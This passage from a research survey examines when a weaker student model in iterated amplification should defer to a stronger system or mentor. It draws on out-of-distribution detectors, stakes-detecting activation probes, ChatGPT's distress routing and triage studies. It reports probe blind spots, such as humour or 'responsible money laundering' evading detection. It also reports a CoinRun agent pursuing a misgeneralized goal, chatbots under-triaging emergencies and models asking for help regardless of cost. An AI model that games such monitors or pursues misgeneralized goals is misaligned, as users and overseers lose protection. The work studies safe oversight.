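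How well a probe transfers seems to depend on whether the new task needs the same kind of skill. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained a probe on trivia to predict whether a model's answer will be right before the model writes anything. Across six models, the probe also worked on questions about cities and birth years, where it beat the best alternative by 5 to 22 AUROC points. On school mathematics problems it was close to chance, and more training data did not help.

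Other results loosely fit this reading. In *CALIBER* (2026), models of 7 and 30 billion parameters that learned calibrated confidence on mathematics were also better calibrated on science and trivia questions, so some training carries over to different subjects. Damani and colleagues' calibration rewards and the CaOPD method, discussed earlier, carried over only partly. In *From Critic to Confidence* (2026), models trained to estimate appliance prices were then tested on electronics. The fine-tuned model's confidence became much less informative. Confidence from a critic, a component that learns to predict the reward during reinforcement learning, held up better.

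Scores on familiar data are a poor guide to which method will do best on unfamiliar data. *LLM Router* (2026) trained six routers, which choose among language models, on science and technology questions and tested them on questions from the humanities and social sciences. They were between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points less accurate than the same routers trained on a broad mixture. The router with the highest score after broad training lost the most and dropped to fourth place. Similarly, in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between sets of mathematics problems.

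Certified thresholds can also fail by being too strict. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold using one set of multiple-choice questions and applied it to another. For two of their models, it accepted no answers. They got the same result when they moved between two sets of open-ended questions, even after adding labelled examples from the new set. A student with such a threshold would make no errors, but it would send every question to the amplified system.

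### Detecting unfamiliar inputs directly

A detector can ignore the student's answer and ask only how unusual the input is. One common method uses the network's internal activations. Let h(x) be the activations for input x, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the activations over the training data. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

D(x)² = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average training input, relative to how much the training inputs vary in that direction. If they have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 counts as a distance of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second. Another method uses the distance to the nearest few training examples. Neither method requires labels, which is a considerable advantage in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), where labels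 take a lot of resources to produce.

A designer might set the detector's cutoff to accept 95% of held-out familiar inputs. The detector then hands over one familiar input in twenty, whether or not the student would have been right. If only 2% of all inputs are unfamiliar, most handoffs are false alarms even when the detector catches every unfamiliar input.

Measuring an input's distance from the training data fails when the activations leave out the relevant difference. A network trained for one task can learn to ignore details that never mattered in training, so two inputs that differ only in such a detail have almost the same activations. A new kind of question that depends on that detail will look familiar.

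Density estimates use a separate generative model instead of the student's activations. This model estimates how probable each input is under the training data, and the system hands over improbable inputs. But probability is a poor measure of familiarity, partly because it falls as a text gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a total probability of 10⁻⁵. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a total of about 10⁻¹⁵, even though each token is less surprising. Averaging over tokens corrects for length but still favours repetitive text. Hein and colleagues cite two studies in which generative models assigned high density to inputs from outside the class they were supposed to model.

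Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are the hardest for any detector to catch. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence. They then classed an image as familiar if the classifier's confidence was above a cutoff. The table shows how many unfamiliar images passed when the cutoff was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

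| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained to be unsure on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 71% |

The extra training solved the problem for noise, helped a lot with house numbers, and did almost nothing for CIFAR-100, whose images look much like those in CIFAR-10.

Kamath and colleagues describe a later version of SQuAD that adds questions whose answers are not in the accompanying passage. These look very similar to the original questions, but a model trained only on answerable questions gets all the new ones wrong because it always picks a phrase from the passage. Rules based on the model's confidence identified them little better than always guessing the more common case. At the extreme, a question's wording stays the same while the facts change. If a new law shortens the notice period for ending a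 lease, "How much notice must a tenant give?" is as familiar as before, and a detector that uses only the question cannot identify the student's answer as out of date.

Kamath and colleagues also argue that abstaining on every unfamiliar input is too conservative, since their model was right on 40 to 50% of questions in most of the unfamiliar sets. This objection is strong when the alternative is no answer, but weaker when a better system can take over. Suppose the student is right 45% of the time, the stronger system is always right, and each call to it counts as 0.05 of an error. Handing over all of these questions then lowers the expected loss per question from 0.55 to 0.05.

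### Combining familiarity with confidence

The simplest combination hands over an input if it is too unusual or the student's confidence is too low. Zheng and colleagues recommend a version that sends severely shifted text straight to human reviewers and applies a confidence threshold to the rest, but they did not build or test the detector for shifted text.

A small classifier can instead combine both kinds of information to estimate the chance that an answer is right. Kamath and colleagues trained one on the model's five highest answer probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage, which varies a lot between sources. The table shows how many questions the system could answer while staying 80% accurate.

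| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 48% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 54% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and one other source | 56% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 75% |

Unfamiliar data helped a little even though it always came from a different source than the test data, and it helped most when the two sources were similar. Two datasets built from web snippets each improved results on the other, while no dataset helped much with questions that require combining several facts. The method closed less than a third of the gap between ranking by confidence alone and a perfect ranking.

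*Trust in One Round* (2026) combines a summary of an answer's meaning with a signal from how the model's internal states change as it writes. The summary was much less reliable on some subjects, the internal-state signal remained more reliable, and the combination tended to follow the stronger of the two. A combination can only help if at least one of its parts responds to the change in subject. An attacker can also craft inputs that cause wrong routing decisions.

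### Unfamiliar questions with familiar parts

The best argument for handing unfamiliar inputs to an amplified system is that a new question can be made of familiar parts. Zhang and Parkes' model, for example, could add short numbers but not long ones. An amplified system built from that model could split a 40-digit sum into two 20-digit sums and pass on the carry. If each part is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, both are right about 96% of the time, while a single call on the whole sum would almost certainly fail. Zhang and Parkes did not run this test, but it requires only what their model could already do.

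Ordinary questions can work the same way. A student model may never have seen a question about who pays when a rented drone damages a vineyard, but it may have seen many about rental contracts, negligence and crop damage. If so, its confident guess about the whole question is less reliable than its answers about the parts, and deferral replaces the guess with those answers.

Splitting a question into parts works when the question is new in its size or in how it combines familiar elements. It does not help when the question depends on a law or a device that appeared after training, because at least one part is then as unfamiliar as the whole. The first split is also a weak point. In the scheme that Evans and colleagues describe, the model learns to break up questions, so one call has to handle the whole unfamiliar question. A learned way of splitting legal questions may not extend to new ones,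 unlike an arithmetic rule for splitting sums, which works at any length.

Critics of Christiano's scheme expect a trained network to give badly wrong outputs on some inputs that never occurred in training but look typical by every measure the training data provide. Checks based on distance and density would both miss such an input, and the student might answer it with high confidence, so it would never reach the amplified system.

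The amplified system can also hit these exceptions, because it consists of calls to the same student and each call could trigger one. Splitting the question in two different ways and comparing the results would catch many of these errors, provided the faulty subquestion does not appear in both decompositions.

One proposal in the same discussions is for the student to request more labels from its overseer whenever it enters a new domain. The objection is that the student also learns from examples when to request labels, and those examples cannot cover every situation. It may therefore fail to request labels on the same unfamiliar inputs that it answers incorrectly.

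Defenders of the scheme reply that a designer can keep retraining the student as the inputs change until its errors become rare. This is reasonable when each error does limited harm and somebody eventually notices it. They concede that the case is harder when even a few errors are too many, because retraining comes only after the student has made them.

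## High-stakes inputs on which the student is confident

An error rate of one in a hundred is high if a wrong answer could kill someone. But with a confidence threshold of 0.95, a student that is right 99% of the time on some kind of question would never hand such a question over.

### Weighing the gain by the harm

The best rule from learning to defer, t(x) − s(x) > c, counts every error as a loss of 1. As before, s(x) and t(x) are the chances that the student and the stronger system are right, and c is the price of a call. If a wrong answer on input x instead causes a loss of L(x), in the same units as c, the gain in accuracy from deferring is worth L(x) times as much, and the student should defer when

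L(x) × [t(x) − s(x)] > c

Here are two invented questions with a call cost of 1.

| | Film trivia | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the student is right | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Chance that the stronger system is right | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Loss from a wrong answer | 2 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm avoided by deferring | 0.7 | 90 |

The student should hand over a question about a drug dose and answer a trivia question itself, even when it is far more confident about the dose. A confidence threshold would hand over the trivia question first.

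The estimate of the loss can be rough. With these accuracies, deferring the dose question is worthwhile whenever the loss from an error exceeds about 111, so a designer who guessed 10,000 when the true figure was 200 would still make the right choice. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 accuracy is much harder to establish. Under the bound used in selective prediction, certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 held-out answers with no mistakes. The calibration errors reported in earlier sections were often several percentage points, far more than the 0.9-point difference between these accuracies. When the stakes are very high, a designer should therefore defer whenever there is good reason to think the stronger system is better, whatever the student's confidence. If the stronger system is no better, calling it does not help, however high the stakes, and the input should go to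 a person or a different system.

Errors on the same input can also differ in harm. Suppose a patient's symptoms have a 3% chance of being an emergency, and the harm is 1,000 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary hospital visit. Advising the patient to stay at home has an expected harm of 30, while sending the patient to hospital has an expected harm of 0.97. A student that is 97% sure the symptoms are harmless should still send the patient to hospital if it has to answer alone. If calling the stronger system adds 0.1 on the same scale and that system can always tell whether the symptoms are an emergency, deferring is better still.

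A student's confidence contains no information about L(x), so the stakes need a separate estimate. Ordinary training penalises a wrong film title and a wrong dose in the same way, and a student can have a confidence of 0.99 on both.

### Recognising what is at stake

The simplest way to estimate stakes is with a fixed list of topics, such as drug doses, chest pain and self-harm, that always go to the stronger system. Anyone can read the list and predict which inputs will be handed off. But the list depends on particular words, so it may miss "I can't see the point of going on" and flag "that exam killed me". A separate language model can classify the whole message, but this adds a model call to every input. A probe on the student's internal activations adds almost no computation, because the student computes those activations anyway.

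McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of such probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call an interaction high-stakes if the text suggests that it might lead to significant harm. To get training data, they had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages for each, varying the tone, length, language and style. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 and any whose rating GPT-4o was unsure about. In early versions of the data, certain words gave away the stakes too often, so they also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could sort using those words.

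The probes, trained on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, were tested on six other datasets, which included medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and requests to use software tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that were prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, and used about a million times less computation. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it further.

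These tests were easier than real use. Half of the test messages were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous messages. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test messages, although people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels.

In real use, high-stakes messages are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At a cutoff that flags 1% of low-stakes messages, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If the probe did equally well on ChatGPT's traffic, then out of every million messages it would flag 215 of the 500 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, along with 9,995 others.

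Only about 2% of those flags would be correct. That can be enough to justify calling a stronger system, though it would be a poor reason to alert a relative or the police. With the figures from the drug example, the 215 correct calls would avoid 19,350 units of harm (90 each), and all 10,210 calls would cost 10,210 units. A call is worthwhile whenever the chance that a message is high-stakes exceeds 1 in 90. The other 285 high-stakes messages would still get the student's answer, which is a reason to lower the cutoff if more than 1 in 90 of the additional flagged messages would be high-stakes.

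McKenzie and colleagues also tested a two-step arrangement. The probe scores every message, a larger model rechecks those the probe is least certain about, and the system averages the two scores. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model rechecked 40% of the messages, the combination did as well as that model did alone on all of them. No combination beat the best monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully chosen prompt, but some came close with a fraction of the compute.

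A designer could not copy the routing step unchanged. The step sends the larger model the messages whose scores are closest to the median, which lies between the high-stakes and low-stakes groups when half of all messages are high-stakes. If only 0.05% are high-stakes, the median message is an ordinary one, and the step would send the larger model harmless requests. In deferral, the stronger system would also have to answer the flagged message, whereas the larger model in these experiments only judged the stakes.

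In hand-written tests, the probe made errors because of wording. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Humour lowered its scores on dangerous requests. It also gave a lower score to a request for ways to harass people when that followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. It could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering".

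Sometimes the input contains no sign of the stakes. An amplified system working out a dose of 0.15 milligrams per kilogram for a 70-kilogram patient might send the student the subquestion "What is 0.15 × 70?". No topic list, classifier or probe could detect from that subquestion that a misplaced decimal point might be fatal, so the call that splits up the original question would have to include a note of what is at stake.

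### Learning when to ask a mentor

A designer could avoid estimating the stakes by assuming that a mistake on any input might be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often a learner would have to ask for help under that assumption.

In their model, an agent receives a sequence of T inputs. For each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. An action's payoff is the chance that it avoids catastrophe on that input, if none has happened before. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the payoffs, so small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1% risk on each input has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 inputs and a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

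The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the fraction of inputs on which the agent asks to go to zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual goal in online learning, where only the average regret per input has to go to zero and the total number of mistakes can grow without limit.

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two inputs, then on input x

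|payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the mentor's action for x′| ≤ K × distance between x and x′

where K is a fixed number. An action that the mentor chose for a similar input is thus nearly as safe as the right one.

Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. For any agent that asks on a vanishing fraction of inputs, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs, which lie between 0 and 1, into equal sections, and either of two actions can be the right one in each section. Asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and grows more dangerous toward the middle, by as much as local generalization allows.

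For example, suppose that K is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks about 1,000 of a million inputs. At least nine tenths of the sections never get a question, so the agent must guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%, but after about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

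The second result is positive and requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and one of two conditions must hold:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every possible combination of actions. The inputs must also be somewhat random, so that they cannot be aimed at a few chosen points.
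- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent who picks each input can force on a learner. The inputs can then be arbitrary.

Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works under either condition.

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights.
2. On a small random share of inputs, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
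3. On the rest, it looks at the action that the chosen policy proposes and searches for a similar input on which the mentor took that action. If there is none, it asks.
4. If there is one, it takes the action.

The first two steps limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the third limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they make the regret and the rate of asking go to zero. The agent does not need information about how harmful a mistake would be, because the guarantee covers every pattern of harm that satisfies local generalization.

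The guarantee takes effect very slowly. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on the rate of asking after T inputs shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1, this factor is 0.1 after a million inputs. For n = 10, it is 0.72, and halving it takes more than four trillion times as many inputs. A real agent might do much better than this bound, but language models represent each input with thousands of numbers. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle stop asking safely, but it does not give a designer a usable estimate of when.

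The regret also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. The theorem assumes a fixed mentor, but in IDA the mentor would be the amplified system, which changes every round. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), extends the approach to agents whose actions can permanently change their surroundings, and guarantees high reward as well as safety.

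### Similar questions with very different harms

Local generalization is least plausible for rare harms, because a small change to a question can make a safe answer dangerous. The answer to "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is usually yes. If the user adds that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, the same answer becomes risky because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding.

Suppose the reassuring answer carries an extra 5% risk of catastrophe for the second patient, and the two questions are 0.001 apart in the student's internal representation. The inequality then requires K to be at least 50. The bound on regret grows in proportion to K, so one sharp boundary like this weakens the guarantee on every input.

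Plaut and colleagues point out that the assumption only has to hold for some way of representing inputs, and the agent need not know which. But the algorithm still has to measure distances in that representation. They suggest using the score from a detector of unfamiliar inputs. However, such a detector may miss the difference between the two questions if very few training questions mention warfarin.

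Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action is catastrophic, the agent must make no mistakes, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even when the inputs are random and the VC dimension is finite. A designer can make the assumption more realistic by adding features for dangers such as pregnancy, age or a drug interaction, so that a question with one of them is far from a question without it. The designer must know these dangers in advance, as when writing a list of topics.

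### Routing conversations about distress

OpenAI has tried stakes-based deferral on a very large scale. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By the end of that month it was testing the system. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the switch is temporary and decided separately for each message.

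For most users, this arrangement lasted only a few months. ChatGPT also had a general router that sent difficult questions to reasoning models, and in December 2025 OpenAI removed it for free users and those on the cheapest subscription. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, slow answers had reduced daily use and the reasoning models were expensive. The change also meant that these users' distress messages were no longer routed. OpenAI justified this by noting that the new fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

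Improving the fast model is a good reason to defer less, since it narrows the gap between s(x) and t(x). But if an error is 10,000 times as bad as making a call, the call is worthwhile unless the gap is below 0.0001, and a better benchmark score does not show that the gap is that small. The reasons for removing the general router also had little to do with distress. Slow answers matter for everyday questions, but distress messages are so rare that sending them to a slower model would hardly affect average response time or total cost.

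OpenAI has since concentrated on the default model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training it to notice risk that builds up over a conversation, since a request that looks ordinary on its own can look alarming after earlier messages. A separate model also writes short "safety summaries" that carry relevant facts into later conversations for a limited time. In internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, performance improved by 39% on suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, although OpenAI gives no starting rate. The summaries give the model information about stakes that the current message does not reveal, and a subquestion in IDA would need to come with similar information.

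Outside tests suggest that detecting distress is still unreliable. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) checked when ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, displayed a crisis helpline banner. For a test patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results.

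In the supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, the banner appeared in 17% of responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% for thoughts listed as active without a method, and 6% for passive thoughts. Nearly all of these appearances came from two of the seven scenarios. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as inverted, appearing more often for less severe cases, but these counts look closer to random.

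Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent without triggering a parental alert. A company may set a higher bar for alerting a parent than for calling a stronger model, so this result does not measure how well routing would work, but a topic list would have caught messages this explicit.

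### Chatbots and medical emergencies

Medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, tests whether a model recognises the stakes in its own answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, then running on the small model GPT-5-mini, 60 written cases in 16 variations each. It had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In the main test, 33 of its 64 responses to emergency cases recommended a less urgent option.

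In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses. It failed on a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the asthma case, it identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then dismissed the danger because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A rule that escalates whenever that warning sign appears would have caught this, even if the model was confident in its conclusion.

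The 52% error rate, however, comes from four written cases covering only two diagnoses. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the basic version of each case in different formats. The table shows how often the models rated the urgency too low on the same four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Urgency too low |
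|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

All the errors in the third row were recommendations that the judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high or symptoms returned. A physician who reviewed some of the answers did not agree that the asthma case required the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, but their results are good evidence that ChatGPT Health's headline error rate does not describe chatbots in general.

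Their results also bear on whether escalation would have helped. On the basic versions of all 60 cases, with the original prompt, ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer 80.0% of the time and the six models averaged 81.8%. On the asthma case without test results, which ChatGPT Health almost always rated below an emergency, the larger group chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. More reasoning did not clearly help either. In a single run with an extra triage instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 gave acceptable answers on 86.7% of cases without extended thinking and 81.7% with it, a difference of three cases. If these scores are a fair guide, t(x) − s(x) was small, and a doctor's second opinion would have helped more than a call to a larger model.

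Newer models still miss emergencies when they answer in their own words. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots in July 2026, and respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The rates over all 150 questions were 5%, 9% and 13%, so an overall average understates how often the models make this error in emergencies, where it does the most harm.

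Other tests have been more favourable. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models generally recognised the cases that needed immediate care but had more trouble distinguishing patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could be observed at home. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that a tool built for physicians tended to be cautious. Caution alone can produce a good score on emergencies, since a model that sends everyone to hospital never misses one. In the urology test, where half of the cases were emergencies, such a model would have been right half the time overall. Most real patients are not emergencies, so it would send many people to hospital unnecessarily.

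## Who decides: the student, a separate gate or an outside rule

A confidence score or an estimate of the stakes leads to a deferral only when something acts on it. The student itself can defer, a separately trained gate can make the decision, or a fixed rule can force a handover.

| Who decides | Information available | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | The whole task so far, and whatever the student has learned about its own ability | No extra model, but calls it did not need | It is confident and wrong, or it asks without regard to price |
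| A gate | The input, a draft answer, the student's internal activations, or a mixture | Examples with known outcomes, and usually a little computation on each input | Its training examples, or the information it reads, leave out the relevant danger |
| A fixed rule | Only the features its designer wrote down | Almost nothing to run, but calls on easy inputs that match the rule | The designer did not foresee the case |

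A system can combine these arrangements. A confidence threshold, for example, is a fixed rule applied to the student's confidence score, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.99 is still accepted.

### A cheap model that consults an advisor

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a tool that lets a cheaper model, the executor, decide when to consult a stronger one, the advisor, during a task. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, explains what happens in a call.

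1. The executor calls the advisor without attaching a question. It chooses only the timing.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the full record of the task, including the instructions, the executor's text and the results of its tool calls.
3. The advisor writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
4. The executor reads the advice and continues the task.

The advisor never takes over, so the executor can still misapply a good plan. The advisor also has no tools of its own, so it cannot read a file that the executor has not opened. If that file contains the bug, an early call may produce poor advice.

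Without extra instructions, executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on some kinds of work, particularly coding. Anthropic tested a short reminder, sent before the second turn if the executor had not yet consulted the advisor. The reminder raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5, a small model, by about 7 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on the pass rate of executors from the larger Sonnet family, although 74% of the reminded attempts called the advisor at once. It slightly lowered the pass rate of Opus, a still more capable family.

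On tasks where the executor normally made its first call at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that a call made that early has little context and can replace a better one later.

These are the developer's own figures, mostly from internal tests. The Haiku result suggests that the model often went without help it needed. The cause could be a failure to detect which tasks were hard, but Haiku may also have detected them and still followed its default instructions too cautiously.

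Anthropic also tested instructions that require a call before the executor first changes a file, even for a one-line edit, as "a checkpoint, not a difficulty judgment". These instructions raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points on a coding benchmark but lowered its accuracy by about 4 points on a browsing benchmark. With Opus, a similar rule added 7 to 10 points on tasks where the model had called too rarely and made almost no difference on a mixed workload. Whether a rule that ignores difficulty works better than the executor's own judgement can therefore depend on the kind of work.

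Such a rule is only text in the executor's instructions, so it works only if the executor follows it. According to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has no setting that forces or caps calls to the advisor.

### Asking without regard to price

The best rule defers when the stronger system's lead over the student, t(x) − s(x), exceeds the penalty for a call. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this comparison when they decide for themselves. Seven open models could answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A right answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, and consulting the expert carried a penalty.

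At the highest penalty for consulting the expert, a model that asked scored −0.5 points or less even when the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored zero. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. They asked more often when they were less confident, so s(x) affected their choices, but the expert's accuracy had little effect. When there was no penalty for asking, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% changed the rate of asking by between −4.3 and +5.6 percentage points. Under the best rule, the rate would have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points.

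You and colleagues then had an outside rule make the decision instead of the models. Eight models answered trivia questions with a larger model as the expert, and the rule chose the model's answer or the expert's, whichever had the higher expected score. With the answers held fixed, the rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's average accuracy, instead of its confidence on each question, did equally well. The gain therefore came from handling price and reliability correctly, and it is not evidence that the models' confidence identified the questions they would get wrong.

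A designer could put the expected scores in the prompt instead, but this can damage the answers. On science questions, a table of scores lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 points. These models ran with reasoning switched off, and reasoning can help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked models to act on a prediction or pass it to a person, in tasks such as predicting loan approvals. Having GPT-5-mini reason more and telling it that an error is four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%.

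They also estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, but 81% for a large Qwen model and 56% for a small one, so size did not predict how readily a model escalated. Two students from successive rounds of IDA could therefore escalate at very different rates under the same instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the small Qwen model to write out the comparison of costs before deciding. When the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction, its decisions were almost perfect, even on a kind of task left out of training. Without that information, the model made up an accuracy, so only about 84% of its decisions were correct. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but the student still needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right.

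Partway through a long task, the work still to do also matters. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for a junior model that can hand over to a senior one at any step. Let b be the junior's current chance of finishing correctly, q the senior's chance, L the loss from a wrong result, γ the price of the call, κ the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. The junior should escalate when

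b < q − γ/L + nκ/L

With q at 0.95, γ at 0.05, L at 1 and κ at 0.001, the threshold is 0.95 with 50 steps left and 0.90 at the end. Handing over early saves more of the junior's steps, so it is worth doing even when the junior is more confident. The rule compares only escalating now with finishing alone, so it doesn't account for what the junior might learn by waiting.

### What gates and fixed rules leave out

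A gate can learn from outcomes without changing the student. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), models working in parallel can propose a request to a peer, and a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters approves or denies it. Training updates only this gate, and treats a request as worth approving if it raised the team's reward, or left the reward unchanged and lowered the remaining cost. Because the gate acts only on requests, it can correct a model that requests help too often, but not one that fails to request help when it should. A gate has to examine every input to catch errors that the student doesn't report.

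Fixed rules are easier to inspect. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (2026) escalates a patient's case when

0.4 × (1 − S) + 0.4 × U + 0.2 × (1 − C) ≥ 0.6

where S stands for the patient's stability, U for urgency and C for the remaining margin of control. Anyone can work out in advance what the rule will do with given values. If each value lies between 0 and 1, one alarming value adds at most 0.4, so it can never trigger escalation alone. That is deliberate, since hospital wards usually respond to combinations of abnormalities, but the rule would pass over a patient whose only danger was a single extreme sign.

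An outside rule can also supplement a student's judgement. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) adds a layer with statistical error control on top of agents that have already learned when to seek support.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied an agent whose own signals failed to show when it needed help. They trained it by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent ignored it and kept running right. The agent had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

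A second agent, trained on the test version, acted as mentor. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. Over 1,000 levels, the researchers compared several ways of deciding when to ask:

- how uncertain the agent's action probabilities were, measured in five ways
- how unusual the screen image was, according to an anomaly detector
- how unusual the agent's internal representation of the screen was, according to the same kind of detector
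- chance, with a fixed probability of asking at every step

Help improved results even when the agent asked rarely. But when it used measures based on action probabilities to decide when to ask, it asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin. With the detector that read its internal representation, it asked throughout the level, regardless of where the coin was. Asking at random worked better than using action probabilities and about as well as using the anomaly detectors, probably because it brought in the mentor early.

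To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two gates on the test levels, with the mentor available. A designer would rarely have such access, but the experiment shows what information each gate's input contains. The gate given the screen requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The gate given only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's internal state apparently did not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could always succeed by running right, so it never needed to detect the coin.

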